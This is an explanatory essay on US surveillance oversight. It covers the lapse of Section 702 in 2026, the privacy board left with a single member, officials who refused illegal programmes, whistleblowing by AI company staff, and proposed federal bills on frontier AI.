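Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, which gives opponents a chance to demand changes in return. The US Congress has relied heavily on such clauses in surveillance law since 2001.

| Power | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 expiring powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 | End of 2005 | Permanent since 2006 |
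| The Patriot Act's power over business records, used for bulk phone collection | End of 2005 | Renewed several times, narrowed in 2015, expired in March 2020 |
| Temporary wiretapping law of 2007 | February 2008 | Extended by 15 days, then expired; Congress passed Section 702 five months later |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024; expired in June 2026 |

Congress usually renewed these powers, and a few expiry dates passed with hardly any debate. The sunset clauses worked better once the public knew what a power allowed. Between 2006 and 2011, Congress repeatedly renewed the business records power, though most members did not understand that it covered everyone's calls. After Snowden's disclosures, the same deadline helped end bulk collection.

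The 2024 deadline also had some effect. The FBI had admitted that its agents improperly searched Section 702 data for information about people at the January 2021 Capitol riot and racial justice protesters. Many members of Congress wanted agents to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. The House rejected this in a 212 to 212 tie, but Congress tightened other rules and renewed the power for only two years. Earlier renewals had lasted much longer (Marquis, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, 2025). FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The numbers had been falling since the FBI changed its search system in 2021, so the 2024 law was not the only cause of the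 drop.

### Section 702 expires

Section 702 was due to end on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supported the bill, calling the programme "rightly controversial" but irreplaceable. The Senate did not take it up, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that both houses instead agreed to another 45 days.

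By June the argument was also about who would run the programme, because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. In Jeffries, Clark and colleagues' *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin* (2026), Democrats objected to both the appointment and the lack of "significant reforms". Himes signed it six weeks after voting for a renewal. The House vote failed, and DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026) reported that the power was about to lapse for the first time, which it did on 12 June.

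But the surveillance has continued, because Congress had provided that any court order already in force would run until it expired, and the court had approved another year of collection in March. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that companies still had to hand over messages, although some lawmakers feared they would refuse and go to court. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. An abrupt end could therefore have done real harm, and the delay gives Congress time to negotiate. It also weakens the sunset clause, because a deadline puts less pressure on the government when it can keep using the power for nine more months.

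The last order runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to ask the court for an individual order for each target, as the 1978 act requires. A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order "to remedy the gap", the Congressional Research Service reports. If a president could replace an expired power with his own order, the sunset clause would have achieved very little.

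Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and some supporters of the programme wanted to renew it before the new members arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which few members want to vote against. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

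### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little value in the bulk phone records, has been unable to work normally since January 2025. It has five seats and needs three members to do business. Trump removed its three Democrats that month, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record noted that the board could then not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

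Two of the Democrats sued. In May 2025 Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled that Trump had fired them illegally and ordered them reinstated, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The former members' chances now look poor, although their case was still open in November, when James (2026) wrote about it in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy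 and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

In April 2026, during the debate on renewal, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) issued the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The report praised the programme and warned that FBI agents may now be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's initials and the name of its only member, Beth Williams. Williams had taken a similar view in 2023, when she dissented from the majority's call for a judge to approve such searches, so there is no reason to think she changed her mind to please Trump. But by 2026 nobody was left on the board to disagree with her, so Congress no longer had both sides to read.

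### Officials who refused

Some checks worked because an official refused to cooperate. In July 1970 President Nixon approved the Huston Plan, which called for more burglaries, mail opening and informants on campuses. Hoover had written objections into the footnotes of the draft, and he then protested to the attorney general. Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover worried that the press would find out and that he would take the blame. He was hardly defending civil liberties, since he was still running COINTELPRO. The agencies still carried on with some of what the plan would have authorised, including the CIA's mail opening.

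That programme ended because of another reluctant official. William Cotter, the chief postal inspector, had worked for the CIA and had known about the mail opening for years, but he acted only when he began to fear that it would become public. In early 1973, as the Watergate scandal grew, he told the agency to get approval from a higher level or stop by 15 February, and it stopped.

Officials also refused after 2001:

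- *The Navy's chief lawyer.* Alberto Mora, whose warning led Rumsfeld to withdraw his approval of the harsh methods at Guantánamo, had first objected in December 2002 and got no result. On 15 January 2003 he gave the Pentagon's general counsel a draft memorandum and said he would sign it that afternoon. Rumsfeld acted the same day.
- *Military lawyers.* In February and March 2003 senior lawyers of all four services warned in writing that harsh methods could expose soldiers to prosecution and endanger captured Americans. Rumsfeld nevertheless approved a shorter list of techniques in April.
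- *FBI agents.* Agents at Guantánamo complained about what they saw, and some kept what they called a "war crimes file" until they received an order to stop. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, told his agents to take no part in such interrogations. That protected the FBI, but the CIA and the armed forces carried on.
- *Justice Department leaders.* In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, would not certify that Stellarwind was lawful. Bush renewed it without his signature. Comey, Mueller and others then prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change it. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but began again four months later with the surveillance court's permission.

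Refusal worked best when an official controlled something the programme needed, such as a signature or access to the mail, and could embarrass his superiors by resigning or putting his objection in writing. Less senior people had much less influence. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, took his concerns about waste and illegal surveillance to Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general, then spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. They dropped the serious charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor one, but by then he had lost his career. Snowden cited Drake's treatment as a reason for not relying on official channels.

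### AI staff and the right to warn

Outsiders also depend on insiders to learn about frontier AI, because companies test their models in private. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, though he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. This was a clear but narrow success. It made criticism easier without changing how the company built its models.

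The resignations of 2026 have had a less definite effect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Public attention to the danger then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged other safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. Comey's threat worked partly because he was still in office, whereas someone who resigns publicly draws attention once and can then no longer see what the company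 is doing or object from inside.

Employees have more power when they act together, since a company can't quickly replace hundreds of researchers. They do not always use it in favour of caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, appealed to the American government but made no threats. By early December Congress had passed no law in response.

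Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer for employees to give warnings. Most protect people who report a crime, but an AI company can take serious risks without breaking any law. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes further. Companies may not punish staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may have none. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed that Congress protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report dangers that are not illegal.

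### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to a comparison by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What it would add | Weak point |
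|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | A federal regulator, with state laws left in place | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Harm can occur inside a company before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

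Schiff's bill resembles FISA, the surveillance law, because it would require outside approval before an action. Regulators would then have to depend on what the applicant tells them, as the surveillance court does. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the companies could check those claims themselves, as the inspector general did with the wiretap applications. Eighteen months is a long time for a technology that changes every few months, but Congress could shorten it.

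A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the president. If he believed that safety tests were helping China win, he could tell it to approve everything. After the Supreme Court's ruling in June, an independent commission would give little more protection. Binding standards in a statute would be harder to set aside because a court could enforce them.

### How long each check took

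The table covers only practices that became public, so it probably makes the checks look more effective than they are. Apart from the objection at Guantánamo, the quickest check took about five years and the slowest almost forty. The inquiry, lawsuit or vote usually followed public exposure. Officials could reinterpret or rewrite a limit set by an order or guideline, but to resume a practice limited by statute they had to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

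| Check | Practice | Years before it was limited | What triggered the change | What later returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, then the FBI guidelines of 1976 | COINTELPRO | 15 (1956–1971) | The Media burglary | Investigations without a factual basis, from 2008 |
| Postal inspector's refusal | CIA mail opening | 20 (1953–1973) | Fear of exposure during Watergate | Nothing similar is known |
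| Ban on assassination | Plots against foreign leaders | 16 (1960–1976) | Ford's remark and the Church Committee | Killing of named enemies, mostly by drone |
| Permanent oversight committees | Covert action with little supervision | 29 (1947–1976) | Hersh's report and the Church Committee | Hidden arms sales to Iran; briefings for only a few leaders after 2001 |
| FISA | National security wiretaps without a judge | 38 (1940–1978) | The Church Committee and the Keith ruling | Stellarwind, then Section 702 |
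| Press report, then court supervision | Stellarwind's wiretaps | 5 (2001–2007) | *New York Times* report | Much of it, under the laws of 2007 and 2008 |
| Navy lawyer's objection | Harsh interrogation at Guantánamo | Six weeks (2002–2003) | Mora's unsigned memorandum | A shorter list of techniques, three months later |
| USA Freedom Act | Bulk phone records | 14 (2001–2015) | Snowden, a court ruling and a sunset clause | A narrower programme, until 2019 |
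| Sunset clause | Collection under Section 702 | 18 (2008–2026) | Failed House vote | It never stopped; existing orders run until March 2027 |
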